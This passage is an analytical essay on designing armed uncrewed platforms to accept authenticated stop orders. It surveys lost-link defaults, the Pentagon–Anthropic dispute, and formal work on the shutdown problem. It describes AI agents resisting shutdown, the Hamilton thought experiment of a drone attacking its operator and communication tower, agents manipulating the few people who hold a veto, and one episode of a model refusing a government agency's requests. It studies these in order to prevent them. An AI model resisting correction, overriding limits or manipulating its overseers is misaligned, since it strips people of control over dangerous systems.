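| Self-neutralize | Denies equipment and secrets to a captor | No one can undo it if the fault was brief |

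A platform can combine these, because its movement and its weapon need separate defaults. A patrol boat could lock its gun at once, loiter for ten minutes, and then sail to a meeting point with the gun still locked.

Two American incidents show why the choice of default action matters. In September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper drone on a combat mission over Afghanistan, and a crewed fighter shot it down before it could leave the country's airspace. In August 2010, a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and entered restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault kept it from following its lost-link instructions. The software that carries out a default action needs as much testing as the weapon does.

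As a second safeguard, many test ranges require a flight termination system, a separate device that lets a safety officer end the flight of a craft that strays. Engineers can also set the device to act automatically if it loses its own signal. Automatic termination is sensible over an empty range, where a crash harms no one. Over a town or a shipping lane, cutting the engine may be the most dangerous choice, so the right default can change during a single flight.

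Underwater craft are different because radio waves barely penetrate seawater. They spend much of their time out of contact, so they have to continue their missions without a link, but their weapons need not keep operating without one.

### Making a weapon harmless when control ends

A 1907 Hague Convention forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed. A 1996 protocol on land mines defines a self-neutralization mechanism as one built into a munition that makes it inoperable. These rules do not govern a patrol boat's gun, but the idea behind them, that a weapon should stop being dangerous when its owner can no longer control it, applies to the gun as well.

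Self-neutralization on a boat can range from erasing data to sinking the hull. Erasing data endangers no one, and it removes one of the main reasons to resist seizures like those of American drones in 2016 and 2022. But a charge that explodes when sailors climb aboard is a weapon against people, so a designer could not treat it as part of a defense limited to materiel targets.

Disarming is easier to justify when the boat is alone, because the worst likely result is the loss of an empty hull. If the boat is screening a crewed destroyer, people could die if it stops firing. The designer might then let the gun keep firing at missiles for a short, fixed period after the link fails.

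One way to build this default is to make permission to fire expire unless the operator's console renews it at regular intervals. If the renewals stop, the gun locks, so a lost stop order still takes effect, but later. The interval has to be short, because a Phalanx could fire its entire magazine before a 60-second permission expired.

This arrangement turns a veto rule back into a form of consent, although people consent to a period of operation rather than to each shot. But an enemy who blocks the renewals can disarm the boat without forging anything.

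### The clause missing from the 2023 directive

A 2012 US Department of Defense directive once set part of the default for armed drones. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorized operator had already selected them.

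Under the clause, a drone could still attack a target that its operator had chosen before the link failed. The clause did not cover autonomous weapons.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive has no such clause and nothing that directly replaces it. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", as one possible cause. The directive does not explain the omission, and there seems to be no official explanation elsewhere. When the Pentagon announced the update, it gave general reasons, such as changes in the department and the world over the previous decade and the requirement to reissue directives periodically.

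The drafters may have thought the clause redundant. Under the 2023 definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is still "intended to only engage" targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, with no exception for a lost link. A drone designed to find new targets when communications fail has an autonomous mode, so it loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. This explanation would fit Michael Horowitz's statement, reported by Breaking Defense, that one aim of the update was to clarify the directive's language.

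Even so, the change removed a useful clause. It specified how a weapon had to behave in a particular emergency, whereas the definition concerns what the weapon is intended to do. If a software error made a drone pick new targets after losing its link, the drone would have violated the old clause, but its developers could still say they had intended it to be semi-autonomous. The clause also gave testers an obvious way to check compliance, which was to cut the link and see whether the drone selected new targets.

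Another provision partly fills the gap by requiring a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its commander's limits to break off or "obtain additional operator input". The 2012 edition said "seek" instead of "obtain". A weapon with a dead link can seek input but cannot obtain it, so the newer wording requires it to stop. But this duty arises only when the weapon reaches one of those limits, so a failed link alone does not trigger it.

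The patrol boat's automatic gun avoids senior review partly because an operator ashore can intervene, which is impossible once the link fails. Automatic firing should therefore end when the link does, and a gun meant to keep firing for longer should go to senior review. A program office could argue that the design still provides supervision whenever the link works, but that reading would count the gun as supervised even while the operator could not reach it.

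### Why the platform must refuse some stop orders

An enemy could exploit a platform that obeyed every stop order, for example by forging one to halt an escort just before attacking the ship it protects. The law of war offers little protection against this because it generally permits misinformation as a ruse.

The platform therefore has to authenticate each order by checking that it comes from someone who holds a valid credential, that no one has altered it, and that it is current, since a genuine order from yesterday may be wrong today. Anti-tamper measures protect the hardware and software that make these checks, including when someone else has physical access to the platform.

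Both editions of the directive require anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the possible consequences of a failure. The 2012 edition refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 edition refers to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The newer wording covers forged stop orders more clearly, because an enemy who only stops a gun from firing has interfered with it without taking control of it. The 2023 edition also requires monitoring after a weapon enters service, to catch changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests of its resistance to interference.

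The directive does not explain how to reconcile these protections with its requirement for clear deactivation procedures. Separate engineering teams could build the two, and the finished weapon could still reject a legitimate stop order because a credential had expired or a receiver was damaged.

The designer has to balance the risk of accepting a forged stop order against the risk of rejecting a genuine one. Stricter checks usually make the first error less likely and the second more likely. The second error resembles a Patriot battery's failure to recognize the British Tornado as friendly. A badly designed boat could similarly fail to recognize its own commander.

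An order to stop needs less proof than an order to fire. The 2007 safety guide called for at least two separate valid messages from authorized people before an uncrewed system fires a weapon. A single valid message can be enough to stop it. A lone boat could even hold fire when it receives a stop order it cannot fully verify, then ask its operators to confirm, because obeying a false order may lose the owner an empty boat, while ignoring a genuine one may kill someone else.

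That argument is weaker for an escort, whose gun may be protecting sailors, and for irreversible steps. An order to pause briefly can require less proof than an order to erase the boat's software or scuttle it.

### A test the machine cannot reinterpret

An ordinary gun authenticates a stop order only by a fixed check of whether the credential is valid. An AI agent that plans and reasons can also consider why the order came. If it receives a valid stop order during an attack, it might conclude that the enemy must have stolen the credential, or that its commander would not have sent the order if better informed.

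Researchers call an agent "corrigible" if it is disposed to tolerate or assist correction and shutdown by those entitled to order them. A corrigible weapon can therefore refuse an enemy's order. But if the weapon can decide for itself who is entitled, it can escape any order by deciding that the sender is not.

The test should therefore depend on where an order comes from, not on whether it seems wise. A commander may have information the machine lacks, such as that the aircraft on its radar is friendly or that a truce has begun. An override exists to deliver orders like these, which can look foolish given only the machine's information.

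The best objection is that an unauthorized person could obtain the credentials. A strange order may then be the only sign of trouble, and a sensible sailor would call back to check. A machine can also report that the order looks suspicious and ask a second officer to confirm it, but it should stop firing first. An escort may need an exception for missiles heading toward a crewed ship. People should write that exception beforehand rather than leave the machine to invent it during an attack.

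If the planning software verifies stop orders, a change to that software could alter the check. A separate component can verify the order and cut the firing circuit directly, so the planner cannot affect the result. Anti-tamper rules usually guard against outsiders, but the designer of a capable AI agent also has to prevent the agent from changing its own stop mechanism.

### Who in the chain of command may stop it

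A valid credential shows that the sender is on the list of people who may stop the platform, but someone still has to decide who goes on that list. For a patrol boat, it could include the operator ashore, the task force commander and the captain of a nearby ship, each of whom may know something the others do not.

The White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, which ordered the update of the weapons directive, defines the chain of command as the "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control "to accomplish a lawful objective". This definition excludes an enemy with a stolen password, but it doesn't settle what the boat should do when one authorized officer orders it to stop and another orders it to continue.

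A workable rule is that anyone on the list may stop the weapon, but only the officer responsible for it may restart it. The platform then does not have to compare ranks or evaluate arguments during an emergency. The list should be short, because each additional name adds a credential to protect and another person who might stop the weapon by mistake.

The reference to a "lawful objective" also creates a problem. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a designer might want a machine to do the same. But while refusing an unlawful order to fire prevents an attack, a machine that refuses a stop order because it classifies it as unlawful keeps firing. Having reasons to decline an attack therefore doesn't give a machine any right to resist shutdown.

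### The rule against a vendor's switch

The company that built the software might also be able to stop it. For AI systems that US forces depend on for their missions, the June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the system's use, disable it, degrade it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

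The rule concerns what a company is able to do, regardless of its intentions. A contract that forbids a company to use a hidden switch still leaves the switch in place, so agencies will need to inspect how a system works and where it runs. For instance, a model on the company's own servers stops working if the company cuts off access, regardless of the contract.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behavior toward given objectives. Neither definition specifies who should have these abilities, but the vendor rule implies that the government must have the final word. This is awkward in practice for large AI models, because the company that trained a model often understands best how to correct it, so the government can have final authority and still depend on the company's skill.

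The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to one year when national security requires them, and must report each exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised companies in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the memorandum's policies would probably become contract requirements.

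### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The memorandum came out three months after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, over how much say a supplier should have. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

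In fall 2025, the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and accused it of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military.

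The Pentagon's formal reasons included a concern that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei, raised this in a memo and added that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its restrictions.

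A commander has good reason to object to such a call. A fast missile can leave a ship's crew half a minute to respond, too little time to consult a supplier. The objection is also democratic, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote after a ruling in the government's favor that military authority and operational control belong to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company". Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that operations become less certain when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

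The evidence did not support the claim that Anthropic had a kill switch. The company showed, without rebuttal, that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after the Pentagon had deployed it. It also could not see what military users typed. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test first. The restrictions on use were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had backed away from its claim about access and that it had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

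On August 27, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but found that these measures went much further. She also pointed to evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Amodei the two sides were "very close".

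In a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform national security functions. The two rulings concern different statutes and different questions about the government's conduct, so neither simply cancels the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ.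 To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

Katsas's concern is about training, through which a company can shape what a model will refuse to do before anyone deploys it. This is harder to rule out than a remote switch. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests malice. But the episode shows that a supplier's choices can block a government user even without a remote switch.

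Testing before deployment is the obvious safeguard. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers replying that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware. That objection is serious, but it applies to every supplier's models. Two appeals court judges were more persuaded by the combination of an unpredictable model and a distrusted supplier. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

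The Pentagon is right that no supplier should be able to turn off a weapon during a battle without the government's approval. On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic's arrangement already met that standard. The larger disagreement was over whether a company may sell a model under a contract that bars certain lawful uses. Such a contract gives the company no way to stop a machine that is already running.

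Corrigibility does not settle that disagreement, because it concerns whether a model accepts correction and shutdown. A model trained to refuse to choose human targets could still accept every authorized stop order, even if the Pentagon might reasonably consider it useless for a particular weapon.

Taking away the vendor's switch also removes a possible safeguard. If a company discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that is already controlling a boat, it may not disable the model without approval under the memorandum, and the vendor rule does not require it to warn anyone. The Pentagon could write contracts that require a warning and name an officer who can be reached at any hour and has the authority to stop the boat.

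## Choosing how the machine values its own survival

A stop order can reach a platform, pass every check and still fail if the platform's control software scores higher by avoiding it. That depends on what the designer rewards, including whether the machine gains anything by staying in operation.

The best-known military illustration comes from Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In May 2023 he told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human operator giving the final go-ahead. According to the society's report, quoted in Willison (2023), training had "reinforced" destroying the sites as the preferred option, and the drone attacked the operator because the operator's refusals got in the way. After its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the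 drone, in Hamilton's words, "starts destroying the communication tower" that carried the operator's orders (Jalopnik, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*).

The Air Force never ran this simulation. The society added a correction to its website on June 2, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. In a statement published by Mezha.Media, he said, "We've never run that experiment," and added that no one needed to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force said his remarks were "taken out of context", according to Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator*.

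The story's logic is useful, though it is not evidence of how real drones behave. The drone gets no points for surviving. It attacks the operator because each refusal keeps it from destroying a target, and the penalty deters only one way of avoiding refusals. A designer who removes every reward for survival can still build a machine that gains by silencing its operator.

### Three designs

Suppose a navy wants an uncrewed boat that tracks submarines and carries a gun to use against missiles. The designers could treat its survival in three ways.

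| Design | What earns points | When a missile approaches | What a stop order costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival as a goal | The mission, plus time in operation | The boat defends itself even if its work is done | Points, always |
| Survival as a means | The mission only | The boat defends itself if it still has work to do | Points, if work remains |
| Self-defense as a permission | The mission only, with a separate rule for the gun | The gun may fire if fixed conditions hold | Nothing for the gun, but perhaps points for the mission software |

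A boat must survive to track submarines, but rewarding survival as a goal in itself can produce very bad results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. Occasionally it can move to a stepping stone, where it loses one point per step, and then to a goal worth a large number of points, *M*, before it returns to the common state. The best policy is to pass through the stepping stone and collect *M*. If the designer also awards *M*/20 for being on the stepping stone, the agent scores best by staying there forever. It then loses a point at every step by the designer's real standard, which is the worst possible result.

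Marklund and his coauthors prove that even a slight mixture of means and ends has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the agent can reach it only rarely. Their example is abstract, but a patrol has similar features. Submarine contacts are rare and a boat can stay afloat in harbor indefinitely, so a large enough bonus for survival would reward it for never leaving.

Designing the machine to value survival only as a means to completing its task avoids that distortion. The machine still has an incentive to resist a stop order, because it can do more of almost any task if it keeps running. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) traces such behavior to goals, tools and awareness of the situation, without any survival instinct.

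Self-defense as a permission is the oldest of the three designs. The Phalanx gun fires on fixed conditions and has no score that a shutdown could lower. The difficulty begins when an AI agent that plans ahead controls the boat and can influence the gun, the radio or the operator. Even if the gun's rule gives survival no value, the agent still has a mission that a stop order would end. Most formal work on shutdown is about whether a designer can make the agent indifferent to being stopped while keeping its mission.

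In that work, "prefers" describes what an agent reliably chooses and implies nothing about feelings.

### Utility indifference

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes a shutdown button as a switch between two goals. The AI follows one goal until someone presses the button, then follows another, which presumably involves shutting itself down. If the AI expects to score higher under the first goal, it has a reason to keep people away from the button.

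Stuart Armstrong proposed cancelling this difference with a correction to the score. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong analyzed the idea, called utility indifference, in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. Suppose the agent takes an action before anyone has decided whether to press the button. Three quantities may depend on that action:

- *N* is the expected mission score in the cases where no one presses the button.
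- *S* is the expected score for shutting down in the cases where someone does.
- *p* is the probability that someone presses it.

Without a correction, the agent's expected score is (1 − *p*)*N* + *pS*. If *N* is 100 and *S* is 0, reducing *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score from 50 to 90, so the agent gains by blocking the button.

Utility indifference adds *N* − *S* to the score if someone presses the button:

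(1 − *p*)*N* + *p*(*S* + *N* − *S*) = *N*

The probability of a press no longer affects the agent's expected score. The agent expects 100 points whether or not a press occurs, so it gains nothing by preventing or causing one. After a press, the correction is already fixed, and the agent can add to its score only by shutting down properly.

The weaknesses also follow from the formula, because an agent that maximizes *N* behaves as if no one will ever press the button. It has no reason to keep the button working, so a boat built this way would make no effort to repair a broken stop-order receiver. It would also start a month-long task an hour before its planned shutdown.

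A less obvious fault is what Soares and his coauthors call managing the news. *N* is an average over only the cases in which no one presses the button. Suppose a patrol finds a submarine half the time and scores 100 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so *N* is 50. If the boat can arrange for someone to press the button after every failed patrol, the remaining cases are all successes and *N* rises to 100, even though the boat finds no more submarines than before.

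### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong, studies agents that learn by trial and error. If an operator takes control whenever such a patrol boat nears a shipping lane, the boat will record low scores for patrols there because the operator keeps cutting them short. It may learn to avoid the lane, or learn that it scores higher when its receiver is off.

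In their model, the agent normally follows its own policy, its rule for choosing actions. When the operator intervenes, the agent switches to an imposed policy with probability θ, which rises toward 1 over time. The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if there were no interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that a common method, Q-learning, has this property. Q-learning keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of how much the agent can earn by taking action *a* in situation *s*, and updates it after each step:

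new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − old *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next situation, α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. The important term is the maximum, which uses the value of the best next action even if the agent then takes a different one. Forcing a different action therefore doesn't change the agent's estimate for the action before it.

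A related method, Sarsa, learns from the action the agent takes next, even if that action was forced, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa fixes this. The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so θ must not approach 1 too quickly. This condition is awkward for a weapon because its operator needs stop orders to work from the first day.

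The result also covers only interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's choices. If a stop order leaves the boat without power for an hour, Q-learning will include the lost hour in its value estimates. And an agent that already understands what the button does can plan to avoid it without learning from any interruption.

### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves how general the difficulty is. His agent can do one of three things about a shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, in which case someone presses it with probability *g*. It can try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause one, which raises it to *h*. These actions change nothing else. If *P* is what the agent expects after a press and *U* is what it expects otherwise, its options are:

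- **Prevent:** *P* with probability *f*, *U* with probability 1 − *f*
- **Leave:** *P* with probability *g*, *U* with probability 1 − *g*
- **Cause:** *P* with probability *h*, *U* with probability 1 − *h*

The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions. A "prospect" here is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

1. The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
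2. It thinks at least one step ahead and predicts what it would do next.
3. It is indifferent to whether it tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results.
4. Moving probability between prospects that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. Its preferences are transitive: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
6. It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

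If such an agent prefers *U* to *P*, it will reliably choose Prevent. If it prefers *P* to *U*, it will reliably choose Cause.

The proof starts from the second condition, which implies that the agent treats its actions as the three gambles above. The third, fourth and fifth conditions imply that the *U* it reaches by interfering is exactly as good as the *U* it reaches by leaving the button alone, and likewise for *P*. The actions then differ only in their odds, and the sixth condition implies that the agent chooses the best odds of the outcome it prefers. A patrol boat that scores more by continuing its mission gets the best odds by preventing the button press.

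The agent would leave the button alone if it had no preference between *U* and *P*. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is rare if the agent always either ranks two prospects or treats them as exactly equal. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in a run of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can lack a preference in at most six, so it has a reason to interfere in at least 30.

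According to a third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the shutdown button later. In Thornley's example, an agent passes up discovering 50 facts now so that it can avoid shutdown and discover 101 later. Making agents impatient would help, but it would make most of them less useful. A point-defense gun is an exception because it has to look only seconds ahead, which is a reason to keep its controls separate from the software that plans a month-long patrol.

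Penalizing interference would break the third condition, but Thornley doubts that this can be the whole solution. Trainers can punish each method of interference they think of, but the agent may learn to avoid only those methods, as Hamilton's story illustrates. The penalty may also be too weak if the agent later finds an unusually large opportunity.

### Preferences only between equally long runs

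Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of prospects. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run ends at shutdown. The agent prefers a good ten-hour patrol to a bad ten-hour patrol, but has no preference between any ten-hour patrol and any twenty-hour one, however good or bad either is.

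People have gaps like this in their preferences, though smaller ones. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with the chips to mint without. No single scale of scores can represent that pattern. Thornley considers an agent to have a gap between two options if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent to do this, he gives it less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length and hides its earlier choices from it. He and his colleagues have reported that this works in simple simulated agents.

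A deployed agent rarely chooses a run length directly, because it can never be certain when someone will shut it down. It chooses between actions that make each length more or less likely. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't pay to shift the odds between outcomes when it has no preference among them, just as someone who likes every flavor equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig a prize wheel. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

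| Action | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each run length. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields one paperclip and resisting yields none. If shutdown comes late, allowing it yields three and resisting yields two. Allowing shutdown is better either way, so the agent allows it, even though its goal is useless to anyone.

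The argument requires that resisting shutdown use at least some resources the agent could have put toward its goal. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, but he names exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because the site was convenient, so he recommends having several ways to shut it down. An agent might also treat a successful escape from shutdown as evidence that it is powerful enough to achieve more.

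For armed platforms, the most attractive feature is that the agent can still protect itself from dangers other than shutdown. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being wrecked does not count. In his example, a trash-collecting robot can cross a busy road at once, with an even chance of being wrecked, or wait for a gap. The shutdown signal will come at the same time either way, so the runs are equally long. The robot waits because its expected score is 3 if it waits and 2 if it crosses at once. A patrol boat built this way could dodge a missile and still give up nothing to avoid a stop order.

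The same definition leaves a dangerous gap because it would count the fighter that shot down the runaway Reaper drone in 2009 as a hazard, like the traffic, and not as a shutdown. An armed drone built this way could have a reason to defend itself against its owner's last means of stopping it. To prevent this, designers would have to list every backup method as a form of shutdown or bar the drone from firing on friendly forces for any reason.

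Thornley acknowledges that his agents can be reckless. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can either work for $1 or steal $2. It will then earn another $100 unless it is shut down early, which has a 1 percent chance of happening if it works and a 99 percent chance if it steals. The expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the agent steals because it ignores how its choice affects the chance of early shutdown. It considers each case separately, and stealing earns $1 more whether shutdown comes early ($2 rather than $1) or late ($102 rather than $101).

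Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid theft. This is reasonable for software that handles money, because people can often reverse the damage. It is a much weaker answer for a gun, because retraining doesn't help a fishing crew whose boat it has already hit. The prospect of shutdown would not restrain such a weapon, so its limits on targets have to be right before anyone deploys it.

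Thornley's agents can also manage the news by committing themselves in advance. In one of his cases, an agent builds a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin lands heads. He expects such commitments to be rare because they use up resources. But a platform that launches smaller drones with standing instructions would already have a way to make such commitments.

### Thorstad's objections

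Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but doubts that it describes an agent that has received a stop order. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat something foul it has picked up on a walk but prefers to drop it when he tells it to. The first preference is unconditional, and the second is conditional on the request. Thorstad thinks Thornley's theorem covers unconditional preferences, while the shutdown problem concerns conditional ones.

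A request to stop can change an agent's behavior in two ways. First, people who urgently ask a machine to stop have probably noticed something wrong, so a machine that cares about the results should expect worse ones if it continues. Second, blocking the button after a request means defying an order, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will treat that differently from blocking a button no one has asked to press. Such an agent fails Thornley's third condition once someone has made a request.

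Thorstad concludes that the problem supports fears of an existential catastrophe only with further assumptions about how little the agent cares about human wishes. Someone building a weapon has reason to worry about smaller disasters too, since one ignored order could sink a ferry. Thorstad shows that Thornley hasn't established that agents will lack the conditional preference, but he doesn't show that they will reliably have it.

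The two effects of a request are also not equally useful in war. An agent that treats an order only as evidence may decide to discount it, and a fixed check on orders is meant to prevent that.

Thorstad's second objection is that Thornley's remedy makes agents perform worse. He compares the reasoning behind it to a bad argument for not paying taxes: you would rather have kept the money whether or not you go to jail, so you should never pay. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely.

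Carissa Cullen, Thornley and their colleagues trained agents of this kind to collect coins in a small grid. In an example that Thorstad bases on their work, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects more coins, while a perfectly trained neutral agent presses it half the time. Cullen and her colleagues score an agent's "usefulness" by comparing its coins with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length, so both agents can get full marks. If the short game offered one coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and the ordinary agent 100. Thorstad points out that there is no upper limit to how much the neutral agent can lose this way.

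He is right about the drawback, which Thornley's theft example also shows. How much it matters depends on who should decide the length of a run. The commander decides how long an uncrewed boat patrols, so the navy loses little if the boat doesn't try to extend its own patrol. The navy could lose more if the boat didn't take into account that careless conduct would lead its operator to end a valuable mission early.

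### Clark's case that a veto is costly to any settled goal

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a harmless goal does not solve the problem. Let *X* be what the agent expects to achieve if no one ever intervenes, *v* the probability that someone does, and *L* the expected loss when that happens. The agent then expects to achieve *X* − *vL*. Other things being equal, it expects to achieve more when people are less likely to intervene, whether its goal is to sink ships or count fish.

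This holds only for what Clark calls a settled goal, meaning that the agent is certain of its goal and expects no benefit from correction. If it thinks the operator might catch its mistakes, a veto can raise its expected score. Clark also excludes agents that cannot rank all their options, so the argument does not cover an agent built to Thornley's design.

A reason to want less oversight doesn't amount to a plan to resist it. Clark lists four responses: comply, become indispensable, influence the overseers, or remove them. For each, the gain over complying is:

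*q*Δ − *c* − *r*(*D* − *vL*)

Here *q* is the chance of success, Δ is the loss that success would avoid, *c* is the loss from making the attempt, *r* is the chance that the attempt provokes an intervention, and *D* is the loss if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *X* is 100, *v* is 0.1 and *L* is 50, so the agent loses 5 points to oversight. Misleading the operator works half the time and recovers 4 of those points when it does. The agent loses 1 point by trying and another 60 if the attempt provokes an intervention. If *r* is 0.2, the expected loss from trying is 11 points, so the agent complies. Trying is worthwhile only if *r* is below about 2 percent. Logs and independent monitors that make interference easy to detect can therefore keep an agent compliant even when its goal gives it a reason to resist.

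Clark adds that even a goal of human welfare may not protect the overseers. An agent with that goal has no reason to kill the people it serves, but it may still gain by manipulating the few who hold the veto. Clark roughly estimates that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people work at the leading AI laboratories and their regulators. If the goal is to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, harming so small a group hardly affects the total. This conclusion assumes that welfare is summed this way and that the agent places no value on being corrected. Still, the same reasoning applies to an escort whose goal is to protect thousands of sailors, because misleading one operator ashore would hardly lower its score.

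### When waiting for the operator pays

"The Off-Switch Game," a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, analyzes how much an agent gains from correction. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the robot is unsure whether its action is good and the person knows, waiting is at least as good as either alternative, because the person will allow good actions and stop bad ones.

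The original game has no deadline, but a boat under attack does. The following version adds one. Its numbers are purely illustrative.

A contact approaches a ship, and the boat escorting the ship must decide whether to fire. The contact is hostile with probability 0.9. Holding fire scores 0. Firing on a hostile gains 100 points if it saves a crew, and firing on a friend costs 500. If the boat fires without waiting, its expected score is:

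0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

Suppose the boat asks an operator who is always right but answers in time only with probability *q*. If the answer comes in time, the boat fires on hostiles and spares friends, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it doesn't, the result depends on the default action. The second column covers an attack on an empty boat, where a successful shot gains only 20.

| Policy | Crew at risk | No crew |
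|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 0 | 0 |
| Fire without waiting | 40 | −32 |
| Wait, and hold fire if no answer comes | 90*q* | 18*q* |
| Wait, and fire if no answer comes | 40 + 50*q* | 50*q* − 32 |

When a crew is at risk and the machine holds fire by default, waiting beats acting alone only if *q* is above 0.44. If the machine fires by default, waiting is better whenever the operator has any chance of answering. The extra 50*q* is the value of the friends the operator saves, which Clark's settled agent leaves out.

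With no crew aboard, the machine's expected score for firing on its own is −32, so it always does better to wait for the operator and hold fire if no answer comes. If it fired when no answer came, it would do worse than a machine with no gun unless the operator answered at least 64 percent of the time.

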